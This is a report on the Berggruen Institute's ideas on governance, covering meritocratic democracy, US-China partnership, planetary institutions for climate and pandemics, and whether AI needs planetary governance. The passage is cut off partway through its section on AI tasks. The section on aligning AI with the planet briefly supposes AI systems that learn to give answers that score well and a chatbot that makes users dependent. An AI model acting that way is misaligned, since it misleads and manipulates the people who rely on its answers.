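# The Berggruen Institute's Idea of Planetary Governance and Its Application to AI

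## The institute and its search for a middle way between West and East

The Berggruen Institute is a think tank in Los Angeles, with further centres in Beijing and Venice, that studies how societies govern themselves. The investor Nicolas Berggruen and the journalist Nathan Gardels founded it in 2010. Much of its recent work concerns planetary governance, the idea that cross-border problems such as climate change and pandemics need institutions of matching scale. Its writers have since extended that work to AI. The institute began, however, by comparing American democracy with Chinese one-party rule, and its founders' later case for cooperating with China grew out of that comparison.

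### The institute and its people

The Berggruen Institute was founded after the financial crisis. According to the institute's *An institute exploring the ideas we need for our changing world*, Berggruen and Gardels met in California with scholars, business leaders and political veterans to discuss the crisis, the apparent failure of Western political institutions and the effect of China's rise on international cooperation. This early period produced the Think Long Committee, which works on reforming California's government, and the 21st Century Council, which brings together former heads of government, technology executives and intellectuals and has held exchanges with China's president, Xi Jinping.

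The institute had an endowment of about $1 billion in 2024, and spent about $19 million in 2022. In 2018 it put $25.5 million into a research centre at Peking University, and the Venice centre followed in 2024. When the institute's founders argue for partnership with China, they speak for an organisation with working relations there, which give them both access and an interest in preserving those relations.

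Its magazine, Noema, grew out of The WorldPost, which the institute launched with HuffPost in 2014 and renamed in 2020. Berggruen is the institute's chairman and Noema's publisher, while Gardels edits the magazine and is a senior adviser to the institute, according to the author notes in Gardels and Berggruen's *America At 250 & Beyond*. The historian Nils Gilman joined in 2017 as research director and became chief operating officer and executive vice president. He left his executive post in 2026, and the World Health Summit's profile *Nils Gilman* lists him as a senior adviser to the institute, deputy editor of Noema, and research director of the Futurific Institute in Basel. He and Jonathan Blake wrote *Children of a Modest Star* (2024), which moved the discussion from nations to planetary problems.

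### Two systems that do not correct themselves

The founders, Berggruen and Gardels, set out their original programme in *Intelligent Governance for the 21st Century* (copyright 2013, published 2012). They start by arguing that American-led globalization after the Cold War spread trade, capital and technology so widely that new powers emerged with their own ideas of good government. They call the result Globalization 2.0, in which countries depend on one another more than before and no single political model suits them all.

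This puts every government under two opposing pressures. Managing the links between economies takes more technical competence at the level of big-city regions, nations and groups of nations, while people who have grown richer and have social media want more say in local decisions. A government can lose its legitimacy if it neglects the first and fails to deliver, or if it neglects the second and loses people's consent.

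Berggruen and Gardels criticised the West as a "consumer democracy" that combines one-person-one-vote elections with a culture of immediate gratification. In such a system, debt piles up, organised interests block reform, and few politicians can risk defending the long term. Berggruen and Gardels compared Western democracy to the financial markets that had just crashed, and argued that it was no better at correcting itself than China's system, which Western readers were used to hearing would decay for that very reason. *Political Meritocracy and Direct Democracy* (2014), a later chapter on the California work, borrows Francis Fukuyama's word "vetocracy" for this condition, in which organised groups can veto whatever threatens their hold on government.

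Berggruen and Gardels's most concrete example, in the preface to the German edition, *Klug regieren* (2013), is Agenda 2010, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's package of labour-market, pension and education reforms. The benefits took years to arrive, and voters removed Schröder before they did. By 2013 Germany had the strongest economy in Europe. Berggruen and Gardels write that democracy had misjudged the value of the reforms, much as bond markets had mispriced Greek debt. The example is weaker than it looks, because an elected government passed the reforms and its defeat did not undo them. Voters may also have objected to who would bear the cost, which is not the same as being short-sighted.

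Berggruen and Gardels credit China's leaders with lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty in three decades, under a system that repeatedly tests senior officials on performance and experience and lets them plan far ahead. But they also call China an autocracy that lacks democratic accountability, transparency, independent courts and free speech. In the review *Of smart governance*, Lodhi, Pakistan's former ambassador to Washington, highlights their points about corruption and growing public demand for checks on arbitrary power. Berggruen and Gardels expect the "red dynasty" to fall as earlier dynasties did unless China allows freer expression and gives the public better ways to hold officials to account.

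Berggruen and Gardels conclude that each side should borrow from the other. China should "lighten up" and the United States should "tighten up". This conclusion is less secure than the premises, because each system's virtues may depend on its vices. Perhaps Chinese officials can plan for thirty years because no election can remove them. If so, a democracy can adopt such planning only by shielding some decisions from its voters, a tradeoff Berggruen and Gardels accept.

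### How a decision would travel

They use "meritocracy" more narrowly than usual, to mean a nonpartisan governing body, permanent or temporary, that reaches consensus by compromise, decides on the basis of knowledge and the long view, and remains accountable. Their example is the technocratic cabinet of Mario Monti, whom Italy's president appointed in late 2011. They write that it rested on popular sovereignty but was shielded from electoral pressure. They call the whole mixed system "intelligent governance". It divides decisions by competence, so citizens take part directly in matters they know and delegate more complex ones to higher levels.

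Shen's *Book review* (2013) for the London School of Economics outlines the institutions most clearly. Voters indirectly elect the lower house, which is structured as a pyramid, and the upper house's members are appointed. Independent monitoring bodies, free media and citizen participation act as checks. Neufutur's review *Intelligent Governance for the 21st Century* (2015), on a small blog, adds that voters choose the pyramid's lowest tier directly and that officials serve limited terms, because more than a decade in a bureaucracy breeds cronyism. Citizens would also watch officials online, as Chinese microblog users did when they exposed party members' excesses.

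Some of this varies between versions. In *New Democracy*, an undated sketch, Berggruen keeps the appointed chamber but has voters elect the parliament directly, adds members chosen by lottery to both houses, and bars party affiliations.

California's Think Long Committee was a group of eminent citizens with experience in public affairs, labour and business. McKinsey's *A middle way for governance*, an article by the institute's founders, describes its first meeting, held at Google's headquarters and attended by both Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger and Gray Davis, the governor he had ousted. In 2011 the committee published a blueprint whose proposals included a "rainy day" fund, a reserve that the state builds up in good years and draws on in bad ones. Politicians facing re-election have little reason to save money for their successors, and the founders think ordinary politics neglects rules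 of this kind. The committee had no power to enact its proposals, but it backed Proposition 2, a ballot measure that set aside part of the state's yearly revenue for reserves and debt. Voters approved the measure in November 2014.

Under the full template, residents would elect local delegates, who would choose the tier above them, and so on up to the lower house. That house would consider the bill for the same fund together with an upper house, whose members could press for a reserve without fearing the next election. Journalists and monitoring bodies would watch both houses. Voters would still have influence through local elections, but unlike in 2014, they would not automatically have the last word.

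### Who corrects the experts?

In *The rule of more*, a Financial Times review, Stephens (2013) thought few readers would quarrel with the diagnosis but many would "cavil" at the hybrid. The problem with the hybrid is accountability. Shen distinguishes accountability through elections from accountability through results, which is the basis of the Chinese Communist Party's claim to rule. A government that answers only for results is safe while growth lasts. Once results turn bad, someone outside the government must be free to say so and someone must be able to replace it, but good past performance provides no procedure for either.

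The proposal keeps elections. Its mixed constitution would choose rulers on merit and control them through democratic elections, with term limits and a free press as further checks. This answers the charge that it would copy Beijing, but leaves a problem with the appointed house. If voters can dismiss its members, the members have to think about the next election, and if voters can't, the remaining check is mostly publicity. Courts and central banks manage this tension with fixed terms and limited mandates, but a legislative chamber has a say over nearly everything.

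Schröder was sympathetic and wrote the foreword to the German edition, but he warned that expert bodies with the power to decide, not only to advise, could raise constitutional questions in Germany.

Hans Kundnani, a researcher on Europe, pressed the point further in Chatham House's *Direct Democracy*, a debate with the founders about their second book. He argued that Western countries have already handed too much power to independent agencies, above all the European Union, and that this is part of what angers voters. The founders' proposed chamber of eminent people sounded to him much like the House of Lords. He also doubted that populism was simply a symptom of decay, because the far-right AfD, a party he dislikes, had brought 1.2 million people back to the polls at Germany's most recent general election after they had sat out the previous one.

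Gardels replied that turnout was not the issue. He blamed the breakdown of the impartial institutions outside the ballot box that let a diverse society sort out its differences and make fair trade-offs. He also denied that the California proposals were a model for everybody. His account of what divided societies lack is fair, but it does not answer Kundnani's worry about the remedy. People who distrust impartial bodies will not trust a new one just because its members are distinguished. The California record only partly supports the founders, since Proposition 2 is evidence for having experts advise and then asking the voters, but little evidence for letting experts decide.

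Another question is how such a system could be put in place. Shen found little discussion of implementation, and Neufutur noted how long bad systems survive even when most people dislike them. Creating an appointed chamber would require the consent of the politicians whose power it would reduce. In the McKinsey article, the founders described their work as at least as much tactical as strategic, an effort to shift public debate gradually.

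### Learning from a rival, and governing with one

The comparison of America and China doesn't require an authority above both. California could adopt multiyear budgets after looking at Chinese planning without giving China any say in its government. Shared authority is a separate proposal, and in their 2012 book Berggruen and Gardels seriously propose it only for Europe, where they want a "strong but limited political union" with its own democratic legitimacy.

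They ask less of the G-20, the forum of large economies. They think it should help supply global public goods, benefits that no country can be shut out of and that one country's use does not diminish, such as financial stability or a safer climate. Its legitimacy should come from nation-states and their publics, and networks of cities and regions should do some of the work. They reject a "world Leviathan". In a piece for McKinsey, they wrote that interdependence without a common identity is hard enough to manage in Europe, and that on a global scale a solution "must remain a distant idea".

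Neither the opening chapter of the 2012 book nor the outline of its other chapters mentions AI. The new forces the book lists are social networks, megacities and the spread of production across the world. It was written in the years after the 2008 crash and is about debt, gridlock and legitimacy, so it would be a mistake to read later concerns about powerful AI into it.

In *Renovating Democracy*, written seven years later, after Donald Trump's election and the Brexit vote, Gardels and Berggruen (2019) were now more worried about demagogues than about timid politicians. They described China as a "harsh mirror" for Western dysfunction but said explicitly that the West should not turn to autocracy. AI does appear this time, both as a technology in which China means to lead and as machinery that will displace workers. To address this displacement, they propose giving every citizen an equity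 share in the companies that own the machines.

The central idea of the book's international chapter is "positive nationalism", which means allegiance to the values of an inclusive society and acceptance that open societies need defined borders. It also means loosening uniform global trade agreements to give governments room for industrial policy. On this view, a country whose citizens feel in control at home can cooperate abroad.

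China is the most important partner. A book excerpt that Gardels reprinted in *Weekend Roundup* argues that neither Washington nor Beijing can lead alone, and that a world order without both will not last. It calls for a "partnership of rivals" on climate, so that the two governments have at least one common purpose while they compete elsewhere. More broadly, the two would guarantee public goods including open trade, stable finance, freedom of navigation and the sharing of health knowledge, but the excerpt does not list AI safety among them.

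The authors do not expect the two countries to agree on values. They describe the partnership as "non-value-based", resting on converging interests, and call the resulting order "one world, many systems". Like-minded democracies would continue to form their own groupings beside it. The arrangement includes restraint, reciprocity and openness about intentions, but each side would also keep enough military capability to strike back if attacked. They hope that joint projects will become part of the balance of power, so that security does not depend on weapons alone.

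Gardels and Berggruen admit that a partnership between two such different traditions has no precedent. They write that China is used to being a dominant power among tributaries, and the United States to balancing states against one another. Their own proposals add a further strain. Positive nationalism encourages both governments to practise more industrial policy, a constant source of quarrels between Washington and Beijing, while they jointly guarantee open trade.

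### Co-becoming and the search for shared values

The institute has also looked for common ground deeper than shared interests. Its Beijing centre runs a programme on *gongsheng* (*kyōsei* in Japanese), a Chinese term it translates as "co-becoming". The institute defines this as a view of the world as made up of "mutually embedded, coexistent, and co-generating entities". The concept is meant to counter the modern picture of the individual as a self-contained agent who exists before entering into relations. If co-becoming is right, people, and by extension societies, are partly products of their relations with others, including other living things.

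This view of what persons are does not settle what states owe each other, though it understandably appeals to an institute that wants rivals to cooperate. Two governments can agree that they shape one another and still fight over the terms of their relationship, and a powerful state could cite mutual embeddedness to argue that a weaker neighbour should defer.

The Universalism project examines the related question of whether values can be universal in a plural world. Its premise is that philosophical, religious and political traditions from many places can contribute to an idea of the universal that "resists homogenization and embraces difference". The familiar worry is that supposedly universal values are really Western. Replacing them with an East Asian concept would raise the same problem, so people outside the tradition must be able to find their own reasons to accept co-becoming, just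 as they must with individual rights. That could take generations. The 2019 partnership can start sooner because it only requires the two governments to recognise a shared danger.

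## Planetary governance: the argument and its critics

In 2019, Gardels and Berggruen proposed a partnership of rivals in which national governments would stay in charge and cooperate with one another. In 2024, Blake and Gilman argued in *Children of a Modest Star* that cooperation among governments cannot solve some problems and that the world needs a new tier of institutions above the nation.

### What makes a problem planetary

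Blake and Gilman start from planetarity, the condition of human beings as one part of Earth's physical and living systems, which cross borders. People have always lived in this condition, but satellites, sensors and computers now reveal it more precisely. Blake and Gilman call the resulting knowledge planetary sapience.

They distinguish the planetary from the international and the global. "International" describes dealings between states, while "global", as in globalization, describes the worldwide movement of things people make and exchange, such as money, goods and ideas. Planetary processes, such as the carbon cycle or the evolution of viruses, began long before there were people, though human activity now disturbs them. When a container ship crosses the Pacific, its cargo is part of global trade and the tariff agreement covering that cargo is international, but the carbon dioxide from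 its funnel enters a planetary system.

In practice the global and the planetary overlap. Blake and Gilman note that the Black Death took eight years to get from Kyrgyzstan to Crimea, while the virus behind COVID-19 got from Wuhan to Europe and North America within three weeks. The virus evolved through a planetary process but spread through a global transport network. An institution with power over pandemics would therefore also need some power over trade and travel.

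Blake and Gilman want government to aim for habitability, meaning the conditions in which complex life in general can flourish. They prefer this to the United Nations' goal of sustainability, which in their view treats nature as a stock of resources for people to manage. In *Governing for the planet*, they describe their aim as "at once generous and selfish", since people cannot thrive in failing ecosystems. By one widely used measure, human activity has already crossed six of the nine limits within which Earth's systems stay safe for people.

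### From shared air to planetary institutions

The argument begins with processes that cross borders. Carbon dioxide from fuel burned in Los Angeles or rural Laos mixes into the same atmosphere and affects the climate everywhere.

Blake and Gilman then look at who has the job of dealing with this. In 1992, 154 states signed the UN's framework convention on climate change, which reaffirms each state's sovereign right to exploit its own resources, including fossil fuels. The 2015 Paris Agreement leaves each state to set and enforce its own goals. Bodies of this kind answer to their member governments, which answer, at best, to their own citizens, so nobody is responsible for the climate as a whole.

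The next step is subsidiarity, the principle that each task belongs to the smallest-scale institution able to handle it effectively. In *Governing In The Planetary Age*, Blake and Gilman trace the principle to Calvinist and then Catholic thought. People usually invoke it to keep power local, but Blake and Gilman also use it to argue for larger institutions. No single country can limit the total carbon in the atmosphere, so the smallest institution that can do so must cover the whole planet.

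They call the resulting scheme planetary subsidiarity. It has three levels:

- Planetary institutions protect habitability. For the climate, one would set the maximum the world may emit each year.
- Nation-states look after development and redistribution. They would decide which industries and regions bear the cost of the cuts, and whether to compensate them.
- Local institutions carry out the policy in ways that suit local conditions. They decide "the how, not the how much", although they may cut more than the required minimum.

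The weakest step in the argument is the claim that bodies answering to states cannot do planetary work. Blake and Gilman list damage to the ozone layer among planetary problems, yet governments have largely dealt with it by treaty. Simon Dalby, who studies climate and geopolitics, calls the ozone regime a notable success in Sluga, Dalby and colleagues' *H-Diplo Roundtable XXVI-24* (2025), a set of scholarly reviews of Blake and Gilman's book that includes their reply. The World Health Organization (WHO), which also answers to states, led the eradication of smallpox. It would be safer to claim only that such bodies struggle when action is expensive and the costs fall unevenly, as they do with fossil fuels. Governments would also resist a planetary authority most in those cases.

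### One outbreak under two systems

Suppose a new virus passes from poultry to workers on a farm. Today the WHO can gather reports, declare an international emergency and advise governments. But it depends on the country's government for access to the farm, and it cannot make any government act. Dalby argues that the WHO's deference to states hampered the investigation of COVID-19 and the coordination of the response.

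Blake and Gilman propose a Planetary Pandemic Agency, and Gardels quotes their account of its powers at length in *The Third Great Decentering*. The agency would monitor livestock, the wildlife trade and places where people are clearing forest, and could step in before a virus reached anyone. If the virus spread anyway, the agency could declare an emergency and order national and local governments to activate defence plans that met its standards. It would also lead the development, production and distribution of vaccines.

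Blake and Gilman wrote *Governing for the planet* just after negotiators missed a May 2024 deadline for a pandemic treaty, a failure they blamed on state sovereignty. They thought diplomats might still reach a deal, but that it would not work while sovereignty remained sacrosanct. The WHO's member states did adopt a legally binding agreement in May 2025, but it cannot open for signature until they settle an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. In May 2026 they extended the negotiations by up to a year, and in November they still aimed to finish by May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

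Under the annex, countries would quickly share pathogen samples and genetic data and get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) report in *WHA79* that developing countries want binding contracts, signed when they give access to a pathogen. The delay supports Blake and Gilman's complaint about slow bargaining between sovereign states, but the dispute is also about who gets the vaccines. A country that expects richer ones to buy up the supply has a reason to withhold its samples, whatever institution asks for them. A planetary agency could settle the dispute by allocating vaccines itself, if poorer countries trusted it to be fair and richer countries obeyed it.

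### Many narrow authorities

In an interview with Blake and Gilman, Long Now (2024) cited a 1946 Gallup poll in which 54 percent of Americans favoured turning the UN into a world government with its own military. Blake and Gilman reject that model, as Berggruen and Gardels had in 2012, and propose planetary institutions that would each have authority over one problem rather than general authority. Experts would lead these institutions and answer to what Blake and Gilman call "new forms of democratic publics", whereas UN agencies represent member states.

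But an institution with a narrow task can still have wide power. Their proposed Planetary Atmospheric Steward would set emissions limits that every government had to obey. A strict enough limit would constrain how people farm, heat their houses and make steel, even though the Steward would not dictate any of these directly.

The historian of ideas Julia Nordblad makes a related criticism in *Governing the Miracle* (2025). Blake and Gilman want each institution to have "just enough authority" for its problem, but Nordblad argues that nobody can determine how much is enough for a system that nobody fully understands. Her example is Biosphere 2, a sealed glass structure in Arizona where eight people tried to live for two years in the early 1990s. Oxygen fell from 21 to 14 percent of the air, and 19 of the 25 vertebrate species inside died out. If scientists could not manage a miniature biosphere,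 they may not be able to divide the real one into separate problems with an agency for each. Biologists also have no single measure of biodiversity that could serve as a target, as temperature does for the climate. Nordblad prefers institutions that assume ignorance and build in wide margins of safety.

Gilman had given a partial answer in the Long Now interview. All scientific findings are provisional, he said, but governments still have to act on the best knowledge they have and revise their decisions as it improves. Officials stressed handwashing early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, then masks once scientists understood that the virus spread through the air. This is a good defence of acting under uncertainty, but it does not settle how far an agency's powers should reach. If each discovery reveals new causes of a problem, the agency will have a reason to ask for more power each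 time.

### Planetary realism

In November 2024, about two weeks after Donald Trump won a second term, the institute held a Planetary Summit in Venice. In his opening address, *Planetary Realism*, Gardels (2024) admitted that the political mood was against the summit's theme. The older realist school of foreign policy sees states as rivals, each pursuing its own security. Gardels argued that shared planetary dangers now make each nation's security depend on the others'. His realism also means accepting that the world is still one of nations and working with what they will support.

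Gardels's main example of a partnership of rivals is climate cooperation between California and China, in which he took part. After Trump announced the United States' first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, Governor Jerry Brown strengthened the state's ties with Chinese provinces and national leaders. The two sides worked to align how they measured emissions in their carbon markets, so that they might one day join the markets. Brown later co-chaired a joint climate institute with Xie Zhenhua, formerly China's top climate official, and in 2024 the institute brought 200 Chinese climate scientists to San Francisco. Brown's successor, Gavin Newsom, toured China's leading clean-energy provinces and met Xi Jinping.

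Gardels also saw some good in "green nationalism", in which governments back clean industry to create jobs or gain an edge over rivals. He said the nation-state is "the legitimacy framework we have", whether or not anyone would have chosen it.

Some of this supports Blake and Gilman's design. They too want cities and regions with similar problems to work together across borders, since Los Angeles, with its fires and droughts, has more in common with Perth or Cape Town than with Miami. They also say that efforts within existing institutions must continue while planetary ones remain a distant prospect. But the Californian example involves no planetary institution. California and its Chinese partners choose their own targets, and either side can withdraw. Gardels's realism is therefore a retreat from Blake and Gilman's design on the question of who sets the total.

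It is a reasonable retreat for the climate, because every tonne of carbon that California avoids helps a little, whatever anyone else does. Gardels calls it a saving grace of the climate problem that many separate actors can work on it at once. The retreat is less reasonable for pandemics, because one government that hides an outbreak can undo the precautions of all the others. Even for the climate, Gardels describes agreements, visits and shared measurements but gives no figure for the emissions they prevented.

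### Compliance without an army

In their book, Blake and Gilman list questions they leave open, including one a friend kept asking them: "Where are the guns?" Sabine Selchow of the European University Institute, another reviewer in the H-Diplo roundtable, repeats much of the list and says she will wait for answers before she returns to the scheme. Dalby points out that the book also contains almost nothing on national security, usually a state's first priority.

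Blake and Gilman reply that security needs rethinking when many of the worst threats are not enemy states. "You cannot deter a virus or compel a carbon compound," they write. That is true, but a planetary institution would give its orders to governments, which respond to threats and incentives. *Governing In The Planetary Age* leaves military matters to nation-states, so the governments receiving those orders would also hold the weapons. Planetary institutions would need some other form of pressure, perhaps trade penalties or control over funds, and Blake and Gilman have not said which.

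Their closest working precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They wrote a case study of it for the Berggruen Institute's *Planetary Compendium*, an online collection of real and imagined examples of planetary governance built with the design group Dark Matter Labs. Other entries cover the Himalayan glaciers and a pilot scheme in Rwanda that gives gorillas digital money, which can be used to pay local people to remove traps. Blake calls the nuclear agency "proto-planetary governance" because a technical body can override national sovereignty within one limited field.

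The agency shows that governments will accept intrusive inspections for a narrow purpose. But it answers to its member states and inspects them by agreement. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and again in 2009, so the agency is a much weaker precedent for controlling a government that no longer consents.

### Experts and their publics

Selchow also notes that Blake and Gilman describe their plan as an "unapologetic call for empowering technocracy". They have not settled who would appoint the experts, or how. Gardels supports the book but shares this worry. In *The Third Great Decentering*, he argues that people will accept the authority of an institution above the nation only if they share a broad view of the world, consent to its goals and can hold it to account. Climate and pandemics, the book's two main cases, are among the subjects people disagree about most bitterly. He would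 therefore work on public opinion before building the institutions.

Blake has since said more about the public's role. *Rethinking Global Governance with the Planetary Compendium* (Blake and Schulz-Forberg, 2026) discusses citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and work out recommendations together, as they have in Ireland and France. Blake also argues that planetary institutions could extend democracy, because nobody currently has a political voice over the Earth systems that affect everyone.

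He concedes, though, that there would have been no time to convene and brief an assembly in the first days of COVID-19, and that an executive must sometimes act first. The Planetary Pandemic Agency's most contentious powers are powers to act first. An assembly could write the agency's rules in advance and review its conduct later, but experts would still decide when to trigger the emergency plans. Berggruen and Gardels's appointed upper house raised the same difficulty, but a national electorate could at least vote for the other chamber.

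### The missing economy

Glenda Sluga, who introduces the roundtable, observes that Blake and Gilman show little interest in capitalism. Nordblad goes further, arguing that they treat the economy as a national matter and so avoid asking who profits from environmental damage and who could afford to stop it. She also suspects that a plan for world governance will be lenient toward billionaires when a billionaire pays for it, although she accepts that private funding does not disqualify an idea.

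The funding does not show why the authors left the subject out, and they do write of "antiplanetary forces" in corporations as well as governments. But the omission is clear, and Blake conceded in the 2026 interview that the book said little about economics, which he called "really tricky".

Blake and Gilman give redistribution to nation-states because, they say, no other institution has ever done it on a meaningful scale. This leaves no institution to redistribute between nations. Nordblad notes that a carbon budget could give larger shares to countries that have polluted less, whereas nobody can divide or exchange the Amazon rainforest in that way. In the interview, Blake suggested that planetary governance might be needed to raise living standards in poorer countries while limiting the damage that some people in richer ones do. This would give the planetary level a large economic role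 that the book assigns to nations, and it would make the scheme harder to win support for. By Blake and Gilman's account, rich countries' fear of global redistribution helped to defeat the movement for world government in the 1940s.

### Whose knowledge counts

Blake and Gilman acknowledge that many indigenous traditions understood people as part of nature long before Western scientists did. They mostly leave those traditions aside, partly because their main readers know Western thought and partly because they value Western science's precision and testable claims. Stefanie Fishel, a roundtable reviewer who has worked with them through the institute, thinks wider reading would have helped them imagine different institutions.

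They agree with her and point to New Zealand, where the body that manages the Whanganui River includes representatives who speak for the river. Blake and Gilman admit that the arrangement falls short of what Māori communities originally asked for, but think it works. They see the most room for such traditions in local government. This concession is limited, because Western science would still guide the planetary institutions that set limits for everyone else.

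Selchow's objection is more basic. She thinks planetary problems differ from older ones in kind as well as size, and that modern institutions helped to cause them. Larger versions of those institutions could therefore reproduce the same way of life. Blake and Gilman answer that criticism alone has not reduced emissions or saved species, and they invite critics to propose institutions of their own. Their reply is partly fair, since Selchow offers no alternative design. But her warning could still be right, and it is harder to dismiss because the book does not discuss economics.

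### Getting there

Blake and Gilman acknowledge that they have no roadmap for the transition to planetary governance. They expect it to follow a disaster, as the League of Nations and the UN followed world wars, and they want a plan to be ready when that disaster comes. Blake now talks of change taking "decades, if not centuries", and says his programme is currently spreading ideas, not trying to influence legislation. Emissions and disease outbreaks require action sooner than that, so for now the existing institutions that he and Gilman consider unfit for the task must handle them.

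## Is AI a planetary problem?

Blake and Gilman argued for planetary institutions mainly on the basis of climate change and pandemics, and AI had only a small part in their argument. Across the institute's writing, AI is partly a tool for understanding the Earth, which governments could use to look after the planet better, and Gardels is enthusiastic about this role. AI is also a possible danger that might itself need planetary government, though Blake and Gilman are more hesitant on this point.

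### AI as an instrument

As an instrument, AI adds to planetary sapience, the knowledge of the Earth that Blake and Gilman attribute to sensors and computers. In one of their examples, from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in late February 2020, satellite images showed a sudden drop in nitrogen dioxide over Wuhan, the first city to lock down. Cars and factories emit this pollutant. The drop spread across China with the lockdowns, so scientists could see political decisions changing the air within weeks.

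Gardels, in *The Infrastructure Of Planetary Sapience*, presents two AI systems as early steps towards more knowledge of this kind. Google's Earth AI is a family of models for satellite imagery, population data and environmental data. An agent built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, draws on all of them to work through complicated questions. Gardels quotes Gilman, who describes three levels of difficulty. The simplest questions are about a recorded fact, such as the highest temperature in New York in August 2020. Harder ones require combining sources, such as how many Louisiana hospitals faced severe storm conditions when Hurricane Katrina came ashore. The hardest require a prediction, such as which Indian cities will have the most vulnerable people at high risk of flooding by a given date.

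Microsoft's Aurora is more specialised. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of geophysical data to predict air quality, ocean waves, the tracks of tropical cyclones and detailed local weather. They reported in *Nature* that it beat the forecasts now in use with a tiny fraction of the computing power, and that others could adapt it cheaply for other uses. This could matter most to countries whose weather services can't afford a supercomputer.

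### From better knowledge to better government

Beyond good forecasts, Gardels hopes that human, machine and Earth intelligence might one day merge into a planetary sapience in which technology restores and maintains the balance of the biosphere. He uses the term differently from Blake and Gilman, for whom planetary sapience is knowledge. They admit that it has so far "mainly revealed wreckage rather than redemption". Gardels's version also includes the will and the power to act on that knowledge.

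Past experience gives little reason to expect that scientific understanding of a planetary problem will lead to the political capacity to manage it. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the atmosphere continuously since 1958, and its concentration has kept rising. Blake and Gilman similarly argue that the science of viruses has improved enormously since the sixteenth century, but the political capacity to stop a pandemic has "scarcely improved at all". This understates what the smallpox eradication campaign achieved, though it fits COVID-19 well enough. An editorial in the Berggruen Institute's *Noema VI* (2025) calls the case for planetary realism "logically compelling" but concedes that politics is moving towards a harder nationalism.

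Knowledge leads to action when the people who have it also benefit from acting. A mayor who sees a cyclone heading for her city can evacuate it without asking any other government. A national government with a climate model has less reason to act, because its country pays for its own emissions cuts while every country shares the benefit. A more precise model might even make agreement harder by showing some countries that they will suffer less than others. Tools like Earth AI and Aurora are therefore likely to help people adapt to damage sooner than they help prevent it. Better sensors could also let governments check one another's emissions, which would make any climate agreement they reached easier to trust.

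### Aligning AI with the planet

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. Antikythera, a research programme on the philosophy of computing that the Berggruen Institute supports and houses, questions whether this is the right long-term aim.

Its director, the philosopher Benjamin Bratton, set out the argument in a lecture. He borrows a distinction from the Polish writer Stanisław Lem between technologies that matter mostly for what they do to the world and those, such as the telescope, that matter mostly for what they reveal about it. Computing does both. For example, nobody could have established that the climate is changing without sensors and simulations. Bratton expects AI to reveal things about life and intelligence as unsettling as Copernicus's discovery that the Earth goes round the sun. If people insist that AI reflect their existing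 beliefs and wishes, they may not learn what it could reveal.

He also notices a tension between two common complaints about AI. Critics in AI ethics say it reproduces the biases of human society, while people worried about alignment say it will depart from human values. Both can be true, but then "human values" is a poor target for alignment unless someone specifies which values.

Bratton proposes alignment in two directions, with "AI aligning to culture's wisdom, culture to AI's disclosures". He wants people to steer AI towards planetary sapience. Whole Earth Codec, an Antikythera project, imagines what this would involve. Its designers would train models mainly on ecological data and treat data about individuals as a small part of the whole. They suggest federated learning, which lets holders of private data help train a shared model without handing the data over.

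Bratton accepts ordinary alignment as a tactic for making systems work and calls AI ethics and alignment necessary but insufficient, so he disagrees with alignment researchers less than it first seems. The comparison with the telescope is the weak part of his argument. Other astronomers could check Galileo's observations with their own telescopes. An AI system can be wrong or, unlike a telescope, can have learned in training to give whatever answers score well. People need ordinary, one-way alignment before they have any reason to change their culture in response to a system's answers.

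People also value a viable planet, but they disagree about how much present comfort to give up for it, and no discovery will settle that disagreement. *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* (Gaffney, Luers and colleagues, 2025) makes the simpler proposal that people should guide the development and use of AI towards planetary stability. This adds planetary stability to the goals people set for AI, without requiring culture to take its direction from AI.

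Co-becoming, the idea at the centre of the Berggruen Institute's work in Beijing, seems to fit well with two-way alignment, but it offers no test for telling good influence from bad. The institute's short definition does not mention AI but is easy to extend to it. Companies build language models from human writing, and the models then change how people write and think, so people and models partly form each other. If a chatbot made its users dependent and its makers then retrained it on those users' conversations, that would clearly be co-becoming too.

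### AI as a danger

Blake and Gilman's list of planetary challenges includes climate change, pandemics, space junk and antibiotic resistance, and ends with "maybe even" new technologies that have "terraforming potential, like bioengineering and artificial intelligence". To terraform is to remake a planet, so the phrase suits AI's physical footprint best. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's environmental risks, supports that reading. Its central finding is that the risks are structural and that AI, on its present course, will speed up environmental harm. It recommends precautionary global rules that treat AI as planetary-scale infrastructure.

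Most fears about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, concern what the systems might do or what people might do with them. By Blake and Gilman's own distinction, AI is global rather than planetary in this respect, because people make and exchange it. Carbon dioxide is a by-product of almost everything people do and comes from billions of sources, and viruses evolve without anyone intending it. Frontier models, by contrast, are built on purpose by a handful of companies, at great expense, on chips located within national borders. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

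A government can inspect a data center, tax it or cut off its electricity, but it has never had that kind of control over a virus. Hardware can still be smuggled across borders, however. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets the gap as a sign of smuggling past American export controls.

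### Four tasks and the institutions they need

Subsidiarity assigns tasks, not technologies, to levels of governance, so it may be better to ask which AI tasks are planetary than whether AI as a whole is. The exercise below applies the principle to four tasks. The choice of tasks and the answers are this report's, not Blake and Gilman's.

**Siting a data centre** is mostly a local matter. The noise, the demand on the grid and the water use affect people nearby, and conditions vary greatly from place to place. *Information is physical*, a study of AI's environmental costs, finds new data centres clustering in regions already short of water. NRDC's *The Global AI Buildout Needs Energy Transition Guardrails* warns of large projects in Latin America and Africa being built near communities that still lack reliable power. A town that wants the investment may agree to poor terms, so national governments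 have reason to set minimum standards. Carbon emissions from generating the power do affect the whole planet, but a planetary limit on emissions would cover them along with those from steel mills and cars, so they give no reason for a separate AI institution.

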